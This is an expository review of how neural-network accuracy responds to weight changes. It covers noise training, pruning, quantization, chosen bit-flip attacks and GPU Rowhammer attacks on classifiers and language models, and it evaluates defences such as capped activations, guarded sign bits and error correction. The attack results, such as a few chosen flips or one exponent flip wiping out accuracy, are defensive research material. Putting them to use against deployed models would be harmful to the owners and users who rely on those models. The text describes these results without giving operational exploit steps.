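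A very large random change to a network's weights can leave its accuracy almost intact. Jankowski and colleagues shuffled the positive weights in each layer among themselves, and did the same with the negative weights, so each position kept its sign. If the weights are normally distributed, the change is about 85% as long as the weight vector. The network trained on the easy task kept nearly all of its accuracy, while the one trained on the hard task lost much of it. A shuffle that did not preserve the signs reduced accuracy to chance.

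### What average accuracy leaves open

Accuracy before and after a change to a network gives only a minimum and a maximum for the share of answers that changed. Jacobson and colleagues did not count the changed answers in their CIFAR-100 experiment, where noise at the 2% level lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.2%. At least 2.1% of the answers must have changed, and the share could be as high as 43% if the original and noisy networks made their mistakes on entirely different images.

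High accuracy under random noise does not rule out a small harmful change to the weights either, and their measurements suggest that such changes exist. At every stage of training, a small change in the direction that raised the loss fastest did much more damage than a larger random change. This matches the calculation for the last layer, where a random change does far less than the most harmful change of the same size. They measured the average loss over batches of images, so the results don't give the smallest change that would alter the answer for a particular image.

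### Training against weight noise

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a small loss L(w), and training against weight noise also requires the loss to stay small when the weights are perturbed. One method, random weight perturbation, minimises the average of L(w + ε) over random changes ε. Each step draws one random change, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

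The other method, sharpness-aware minimisation, aims at the worst nearby weights. It tries to minimise

max L(w + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ.

Finding this maximum takes too much computation, so the program takes a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and treats the result as the worst case. It then uses the gradient there to update the original weights. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so training takes roughly twice as much computation.

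The two methods penalise different features of the loss. Near a minimum, noise with standard deviation σ on each of k weights raises the loss on average by about

½ σ² (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_k),

where the λ's are the curvatures of the loss in k perpendicular directions. A random change of total length ρ therefore raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the average curvature. The worst change of the same length raises it by about ½ρ² times the largest curvature. If a few directions are very steep and millions are nearly flat, the average says little about the steepest direction.

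The table gives some of Jacobson and colleagues' results for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. Each column after the first gives the accuracy at one noise level in the test.

| Training | No noise | 2% | 5% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Average over noise of 5% | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Average over noise of 8% | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
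| Worst nearby weights, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3% | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.9% |
| Worst nearby weights, ρ = 0.8 | 72.3% | 71.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

Averaging over 8% noise raised accuracy by 14 points at the highest noise level tested but lowered it by 2.3 points without noise. Training at the worst nearby weights with ρ = 0.3 improved accuracy even without noise and worked best under weak noise, but it helped less than averaging under strong noise. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern in all seven image networks they compared, with the worst-case method performing better at 2% noise and the averaging method at 7%.

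With the averaging method, the best training noise was always stronger than the noise in the test. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the loss for new data, which is the loss on noisy training data plus a term that shrinks as the training noise grows. Stronger noise can therefore lower the total. But the bound is too loose to guarantee anything here. For a network with about 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, the extra term exceeds 6 even when the noise is as large as a typical weight, while guessing evenly among 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6.

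A second experiment gives better support for the explanation. Jacobson and colleagues compared networks on Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, and found that training with stronger noise made the network fit its training data less well but classify new images more accurately. With 5% noise at test time, the network trained with 5% noise correctly classified 79% of the training images and 49% of the test images, while the one trained with 8% noise correctly classified only 68% of the training images but 54% of the test images.

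### Why large worst-case perturbations stall training

At ρ = 0.8, the worst-case method was worse than ordinary training at every noise level. Jacobson and colleagues traced the problem to small gradients. Stepping in the steepest direction pushes training quickly towards flat regions of the loss, where small weight changes have little effect. The gradient is also small there, so each update barely moves the weights. With a large ρ, training reaches such a region before the network has learned much, and then makes little progress.

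Random perturbations cause the same problem to a lesser degree because random directions are rarely steep. The gradients were smallest early in training, when the updates would normally be largest, so Jacobson and colleagues started the perturbations at zero and increased them gradually. The best ρ then rose from 0.3 or less to 1.0, and accuracy at the 7% level rose from 53.6% to 60.2%. The averaging method improved from 61.4% to 65.3%.

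Neither method gives a certificate. The worst-case method searches only one direction from each set of weights. Jacobson and colleagues tested the finished networks only with random noise, so their results don't show how well the networks would resist a weight change chosen to alter a particular answer.

### Removing weights

Pruning sets weights to zero, usually to save memory and computing time. The size of the change depends largely on which weights are removed. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, removing the half closest to zero makes a change 27% as long as the original weight vector, compared with 71% for a random half. Removing nine-tenths of the weights makes a change of 75% if those closest to zero are removed first, and 95% if they are chosen at random.

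A third option is to estimate each weight's importance. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) multiplied every weight by its accumulated gradient on 100 training examples and removed the weights with the lowest products. They compared this method with removing the smallest weights and removing weights at random, using two language networks, BERT (a transformer) and the older BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. For every setting, they trained 30 networks from different starting weights. They compared the most common answer of the 30 pruned networks with the most common answer of 30 unpruned ones.

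The table gives the percentage of test items for which the most common answer changed. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Training continued after each round of removal.

| Network and method | 20% removed | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, by importance | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| BERT, by size | 3 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 66 |
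| BERT, random | 4 | 11 | 17 | 66 | 66 |
| BiLSTM, by importance | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| BiLSTM, by size | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
| BiLSTM, random | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 46 |

Randomly removing half the weights changed about twice as many of BERT's answers as the other two methods did. Randomly removing 90% changed 66% of the answers, about as many as would change if the pruned networks gave every item the same answer. For BiLSTM, the choice of method made almost no difference when up to 70% of the weights were removed. The number of changed answers didn't grow over that range either, so much of the 5% or 6% that changed may come from retraining rather than removal.

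Most of the networks in the stealth-attack experiments had at least one neuron that could be removed without changing any answer on the validation set.

### Which answers change after pruning

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) introduced the method of comparing most common answers in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks with 50 layers on ImageNet, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They also rounded the weights of trained networks. They then counted how many of 50,000 images had a different most common answer among the compressed networks than among the uncompressed ones.

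| Compression | Average accuracy | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 2,093 |

Removing half of the weights lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points and changed the most common answer for 4.4% of the images. Many of these images were hard for people too. In a study with 85 participants, 59% of the affected images in a sample contained several objects that could justify different labels, compared with 40% of the other images. Participants judged the label to be wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others.

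The 16-bit result suggests that compression did not cause all of these changes. Rounding to 16 bits normally changes a weight by at most about 0.05%, yet it changed more answers than removing 30% of the weights did. Hooker and colleagues describe training a separate group of networks for each compression method. If 30 networks are almost evenly split on an image, the majority answer can easily be different in another 30. About 2,000 images may therefore change even without compression, and only the counts with 70% and 90% of the weights removed are clearly higher.

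Hooker and colleagues also report that uncompressed networks were right on only 40% of a sample of the affected images. Tropeano and colleagues found a similar pattern in text: pruning lowered accuracy far more on the affected items than on average. Some of this pattern follows from selecting items on which networks disagree. When two networks disagree, at most one can be right, so their accuracies on such items cannot add up to more than 100%. The results still show that the losses fall on a minority of inputs, but they make these inputs look more unusual than they are.

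Retraining after pruning makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) includes a control in which a vision transformer was trained further without pruning. Its predictions matched the original's on only 90.0% of 5,000 validation images. If 10% of a network's answers change after it is pruned and retrained, the retraining alone may explain the change.

### Rounding to fewer bits

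Rounding a trained network requires no retraining that could confound the comparison. A weight stored in 8 bits can take 256 values. If these values are evenly spaced between plus and minus the largest weight in a filter, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.2% of that largest weight. With 4 bits it is about 4%, close to the noise levels that lowered the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy by 7 to 23 points. Practical 4-bit formats usually give small groups of weights their own spacing, which reduces the error.

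In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image networks with software that prepares them for phones and servers, then tested them on 7,854 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision preserved every answer. The 8-bit conversions rounded both the weights and the values passed between layers, using 256 sample images to choose the range for those values.

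Only 4 of the 14 main 8-bit conversions kept accuracy within Rane's limit of one percentage point, and in those four, between 2.4% and 4.1% of the answers changed. In the other ten, the loss exceeded the limit or Rane could not rule out that it did. One network lost 84 points. A small rounding error in each weight therefore does not guarantee that even average accuracy is preserved, at least when the software also rounds the values between layers.

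The choice of sample images alone had a large effect. Rane converted the 50-layer network ResNet-50 twice with the same software, using different sets of 256 sample images. The two versions disagreed with each other on 3.4% of the test images, almost as many as the 4.1% on which the first version disagreed with the original network.

Converting ResNet-50 to 16-bit changed only 10 of its answers, or 0.13%, whereas Hooker and colleagues counted 4.0% in 2019. The image sets differ, but the gap supports the suspicion that most of the changes counted in 2019 came from separate training.

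Rounding to a single bit keeps only the sign of each weight. When Jankowski and colleagues did this to their small digit networks, the one that separates 0 from 7 lost little accuracy, but the one that separates 7 from 9 did no better than chance. Removing the smallest weights before rounding restored much of the lost accuracy. One-bit rounding makes every weight the same size, so weights close to zero count as much as the largest ones unless they are removed.

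### How gains and losses cancel

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted changed answers for two Cloudflare language models that are classifiers because they choose one option from a fixed list. The table shows their counts for the larger model, Clef (27 billion weights), alongside Rane's for ResNet-50.

| Network and format | Inputs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Change in accuracy |
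|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 7,854 | 114 | 102 | 104 | −0.15 points |
| Clef, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 31,275 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −0.07 points |
| Clef, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 31,275 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 points |
| Clef, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 31,275 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 points |

Accuracy depends only on the difference between the first two kinds of change. In the third row, 1,000 answers changed, but the number of correct answers fell by only six, because 436 right answers became wrong and 430 wrong answers became right. By accuracy alone, this version looks better than the 8-bit one, although it changed almost four times as many answers.

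Gains and losses are nearly equal even though the model starts out right 84% of the time. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains this by the gap between the model's best and second-best options, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more easily, and in the paper's experiments they changed at least twice as often as right ones. When they change, they also become right somewhat more often than chance would predict. In the third row, about 1.7% of Clef's right answers changed, compared with 11% of its wrong ones, and three-quarters of the wrong answers that changed became right.

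*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether disagreement between two rounded copies of a model indicates a wrong answer. The Clef counts suggest that comparing a rounded copy with the original could help identify wrong answers. The original model was wrong on 56% of the questions where the Q4_K_M version disagreed with it, compared with 16% of all questions. This check would miss most errors, because the two versions gave the same wrong answer to about 4,500 questions.

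### Changed answers without changed weights

Some answers change even when the weights stay the same. A computer rounds the result of each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different scores. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this effect on 2,400 questions. Restarting the server for Clef's NVFP4 version with identical settings changed up to 22 answers. Processing the original model's questions in groups of eight instead of one at a time changed 15 answers. Restarting a different program, which handles one question at a time, changed no answers.

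Changes in answers can be attributed to rounding only if they exceed these differences between restarts. On the same 2,400 questions, and with the same program for both versions, NVFP4 changed 136 answers, Q4_K_M 84 and the 8-bit format 25. Both 4-bit formats changed far more answers than restarts did, while the 8-bit result is close to the largest difference between restarts. The totals in the previous table also include the effect of changing programs, which by itself altered about 156 of Clef's 31,275 answers.

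Rane found that conversions that preserve accuracy mostly change answers on which the original network was nearly undecided. Conversions that badly damage accuracy also change many confident answers. In one typical case, ResNet-50 gave a photograph a probability of 14% for golden retriever and 12% for cocker spaniel, and an 8-bit version reversed the order. A network's owner can use this pattern to check a conversion. Rane took a separate pool of images and selected the 200 for which the original network's two highest probabilities were closest. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed its answer on 51 of these images, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Every conversion that changed at least 0.5% of the answers on the full test set could be detected because it also changed at least one answer on the 200 selected images.

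Rounding the weights is less likely to change a confident answer, but it still can. Clef gave its chosen option a probability of at least 90% on 19,233 questions. Neither 8-bit version changed any of those answers, while Q4_K_M changed 4 and NVFP4 changed 28.

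## Memory errors in the hardware that runs networks

Rounding changes every weight slightly, whereas a memory error may change only one weight but can multiply it by more than 10³⁸. The smallest such error is a bit flip, which changes one binary digit (bit) in a weight's stored value.

### How one bit changes a weight

A common number format uses 32 bits per weight: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. If the sign bit is s, the stored exponent e and the stored fraction m, the weight is

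(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2²³).

The weight 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes the weight.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.156250015 |
| Eighth-highest fraction bit | 0.15673828 |
| Sign bit | −0.15625 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |

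Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, use the same example but print 0.15625828 for the second row, apparently by mistake.

The highest exponent bit is 0 for every weight with magnitude below 2, which covers nearly all weights in a typical trained network. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or produces an infinite or invalid value if the weight's magnitude was between 1 and 2. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight, so at worst it has about the same effect as removing the weight.

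Formats with fewer bits limit the damage. A 16-bit format with five exponent bits turns 0.15625 into 10,240 when its highest exponent bit flips. An 8-bit format often stores a whole number from −128 to 127, with no exponent, and the program multiplies it by a step size shared by the whole layer. Flipping the highest bit turns 5 into −123, but the new weight is still no larger in magnitude than the layer's largest weights.

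### Random and chosen flips

In a fault-injection study, researchers use software to change stored bits and then test the network. Hong and colleagues did this with 19 image classifiers. In eight small networks for handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time. In larger networks they tested only the exponent bits, and in the ImageNet networks only the highest exponent bit of 20,000 sampled weights. They called a weight vulnerable if a single flip in it could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth.

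In 18 of the 19 networks, between 41% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The other network used an activation function that lets negative totals through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable. A ReLU turns a huge negative total into zero, so flips in negative weights are mostly harmless. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues recorded the direction of the flips, every harmful flip changed a 0 to a 1. All 19 networks had at least one weight in which a single flip removed more than 90% of the accuracy.

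The chance that a random flip does serious damage is much lower than these shares, because the flip usually misses the critical bit. In ResNet-50, 47.8% of the sampled weights were vulnerable, each through one of its 32 bits, so a random flip has about a 1.5% chance of doing serious damage. By this estimate, 100 random flips have a 78% chance of including at least one harmful one.

Networks with 8-bit weights tolerate random bit flips far better than flips chosen by an attacker. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer ImageNet network by less than one percentage point. Thirteen chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. In five trials on CIFAR-10, 7 to 17 chosen flips reduced a 20-layer network's accuracy from 92% to near chance. The attacker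 used a small sample of images to choose these flips. In *BDFA*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.96% to 13.94% with four flips, without such a sample.

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped only the sign bits of weights in 48 ImageNet networks. In many of the networks, even 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. In ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million weights, that many flips would typically change the weight vector by about an eighth of its Euclidean length. But ten chosen flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of the 48 networks, and two removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy.

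They found the same contrast in three language models, which they tested on 50 mathematics questions. These models generate text instead of choosing a class. The table shows their results beside those of Rakin and colleagues. In each language model, the random and chosen flips fell in the same part of the network.

| Network | Random flips | Accuracy | Chosen flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
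| ResNet-18, 8-bit weights | 100 | 69.8% → about 69% | 13 | 69.8% → 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27 | 78% → 70% | 2 | 78% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 86% → 80% | 28 | 86% → 4% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 100 | 94% → 92% | 17 | 94% → 0% |

With only 50 questions, each answer counts for two percentage points, so the small losses under random flips may be due to chance. The losses under chosen flips are too large to be due to chance. For exponent bits, random and chosen flips have almost the same effect. A single flip in the highest exponent bit of a random weight reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 6%.

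The results for sign flips seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who concluded that such flips cannot do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most 2. But they tested one flip at a time, and tested every bit only in their small digit networks. Their argument also considers only the size of the change, but the effect on the scores depends on the signal passing through the weight too. Galil and colleagues found an 8-bit version of ResNet-50 that lost 99.4% of its accuracy after one sign flip.

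Some of their figures for text classifiers are harder to interpret. For BERT on a two-class sentiment task, they report a baseline accuracy of 93% and an average loss of 82% of that accuracy over the first ten attack settings. The remaining accuracy is about 16%, well below the roughly 50% that a classifier would score by giving every text the same answer. Either the flips reversed most answers, or the scoring counted invalid outputs as errors.

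Like a stealth attack, a chosen bit flip can also change one answer and leave most others intact. In a CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million weights, Hong and colleagues found up to about 8,000 bits that could each be flipped alone to move a chosen image into a specified wrong class, while the network lost less than 5% of its accuracy. That limit is much looser than the zero tolerance in the stealth-attack experiments, so an owner with a validation set might still notice the flip.

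### Capping activations and guarding weights

A huge weight does damage because it produces a huge output, which outweighs all the other signals in the next layer. Hong and colleagues limited this by capping the ReLU's output at 6. In AlexNet, this cut the share of vulnerable weights from 47% to 3%, and most of the remaining accuracy losses stayed within 10%. In digit networks, storing weights with fewer bits cut the share from 50% to between 1% and 2%. Both measures often require retraining the network from scratch.

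These figures describe single flips, but 13 chosen flips destroyed the accuracy of Rakin and colleagues' 8-bit network even though its weights were bounded. Capping weights is also a poor defence against sign flips, which do damage without creating huge weights. Another proposed defence multiplies all stored weights by a constant and divides by it when the network runs. This shrinks errors that add a fixed amount to a weight, but it does not correct a reversed sign, and Galil and colleagues confirmed that it had no effect on their attack.

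The most direct way to protect sign bits is to store three copies of each and take a majority vote. The two extra copies add 2 bits to each weight, or 6% for a 32-bit weight and 25% for an 8-bit weight, and the program also has to compare the copies. Copying only the sign bits avoids most of the increase in memory use that Galil and colleagues object to in full copies.

Galil and colleagues instead protected only the weights their method ranked as most critical, then ran Rakin and colleagues' attack with up to ten flips. The table shows the average share of accuracy each network lost.

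| Network | No weights guarded | About 0.001% guarded | About 1% guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 39% | 1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 41% | 0.2% |

They write that guarding 1% of the weights "nullifies the attack on every model we tried", but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. The test also allows only ten flips, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with more flips in the other 99% of the weights.

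### Flips in real memory

Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let one program alter data that belongs to another. Hong and colleagues only simulated its effect on neural networks, using records of flips from 12 sets of memory. Flips from 0 to 1 ranged from 1,365 to 21,538 across the sets, so the risk depends heavily on the individual chips.

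Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in the memory of a real graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, with its optional error correction turned off. They found eight flips in four banks (separate sections of the memory) and used four of them to attack five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. The attacker was an ordinary user who shared the card with the program running the classifier.

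Two of the four flips landed on the highest exponent bit of a weight. With one of these, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other four networks also ended at 0.1% or lower. The other two flips landed on fraction bits and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This dependence on bit position matches the worked example.

For each flip and network, Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts and reported the one with the worst accuracy. Each attempt applied the flip to a different weight, at the same position within it. The figures therefore show the damage an attacker can do by trying repeatedly, not the typical effect of a random memory fault. For one of the two exponent flips, eight attempts raised the average accuracy loss across the five networks above 99%. Networks with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged, because none of the flips hit their highest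 exponent bit.

The same methods produced no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, but Lin and colleagues do not conclude that these cards are safe. The A100 has a different kind of memory with built-in error correction, which may have hidden single flips. A different access pattern might also have produced flips.

The number of flips found on the A6000 depends heavily on the pattern. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on that model, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. On three related cards, they found from about 73,000 to 378,000. A test that finds few flips can therefore greatly underestimate how many are possible on the same hardware, just as a test with random noise can miss a nearby error in a classifier.

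### Error-correcting memory

After the 2025 demonstration, NVIDIA urged customers to turn on system-level error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the memory system can detect and repair a flipped bit. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that on the A6000 it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

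The error-correcting code appears to protect the data in blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one flip per block and detects two, but with three or more it may change the data to a wrong value without warning. The eight flips of 2025 were spread over four banks, so the code would have repaired each one as a single error.

With error correction off, the 2026 experiments found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 blocks with three. These blocks contain about 0.4% of all the flips, and the code could have repaired the other 99.6%. More flips were beyond repair than in 2025 because the number of pairs in the same block grows with the square of the number of flips. On the most vulnerable card, the A5000, the team found about 94,000 flips in four banks, which hold about 16.8 million blocks. If those flips had fallen at random, about 265 blocks would have contained two, close to the actual 306. For eight flips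 on the A6000, the expected number of such blocks is about one millionth.

When Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on the A6000 with error correction on, they caused about one detected but uncorrectable error per hour. Each one makes the card unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud service. They also showed that an attacker could gain control of the system despite error correction. These results demonstrate harm to the computer. The same errors could plausibly ruin a classifier's accuracy too, but that is an inference from the earlier experiments. NVIDIA published updated guidance in August 2026, according to a notice from OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium.

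A checksum of the weights can complement error correction by revealing flipped bits. The owner has to compute it from the copy in working memory, because a flip there leaves the file on disk intact. Each check requires reading all the weights, and a flip can affect the network's answers until the next check. If the checksum has changed, the owner can reload the weights from the file.

### Faults without an attacker

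Radiation can flip a stored bit, and a defective processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A flipped bit in a weight affects every later input until someone reloads the network, while a single wrong sum affects only the input being processed. Error-correcting memory doesn't catch a wrong sum, because the sum is already wrong when it reaches memory. Running each input on two processors and comparing the answers would reveal many such errors, but it roughly doubles the computation. Settling a disagreement by majority vote takes a third run.

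Analog chips have a different kind of error. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory device and can use less energy than digital processors. Jacobson and colleagues list circuit noise, manufacturing differences and component drift over time as sources of error. Their experiments simulate these errors in software as weight noise, so the harm to a real analog classifier is inferred. The simulations also do not show how quickly a real chip would reach a given noise level.

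They justify modeling the errors as Gaussian noise with two arguments. If the errors have a nonzero average, a constant shift in the weights can compensate for it. If the errors aren't Gaussian, each neuron still adds up many of them, and the sum is close to Gaussian. The second argument requires many errors that are largely independent and similar in size. Errors from drift may not be independent. For example, if every conductance in a ReLU network without biases fell by the same 5%, all the scores would shrink by the same factor and no answer would change. A bit flip violates the condition of similar size, since a single enormous error dominates the sum. Training with Gaussian weight noise helped in these simulations, but it therefore doesn't guarantee protection against exponent flips.

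Wurm's hardness result covers bit-flip attacks, radiation and analog errors. It concerns what these faults could do and does not address how likely they are.

### Combining effect and frequency

To estimate the risk from accidental bit flips, we need both the rate of flips and the share that do harm. The injection studies measure only the share that do harm. The Rowhammer studies count flips caused by deliberate hammering, so their counts don't apply to memory in ordinary use.

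Suppose, for illustration, that unprotected memory has one random bit flip per gigabyte per year. ResNet-50 with 32-bit weights takes up about 0.1 gigabytes, and about 1.5% of random flips seriously damage it. One copy would then have a harmful flip about once in 650 years, but a company running 10,000 copies could expect about 15 a year. If capping the activations helped ResNet-50 as much as it helped AlexNet, the company could expect about one a year. All these rates of harmful flips are proportional to the assumed flip rate.
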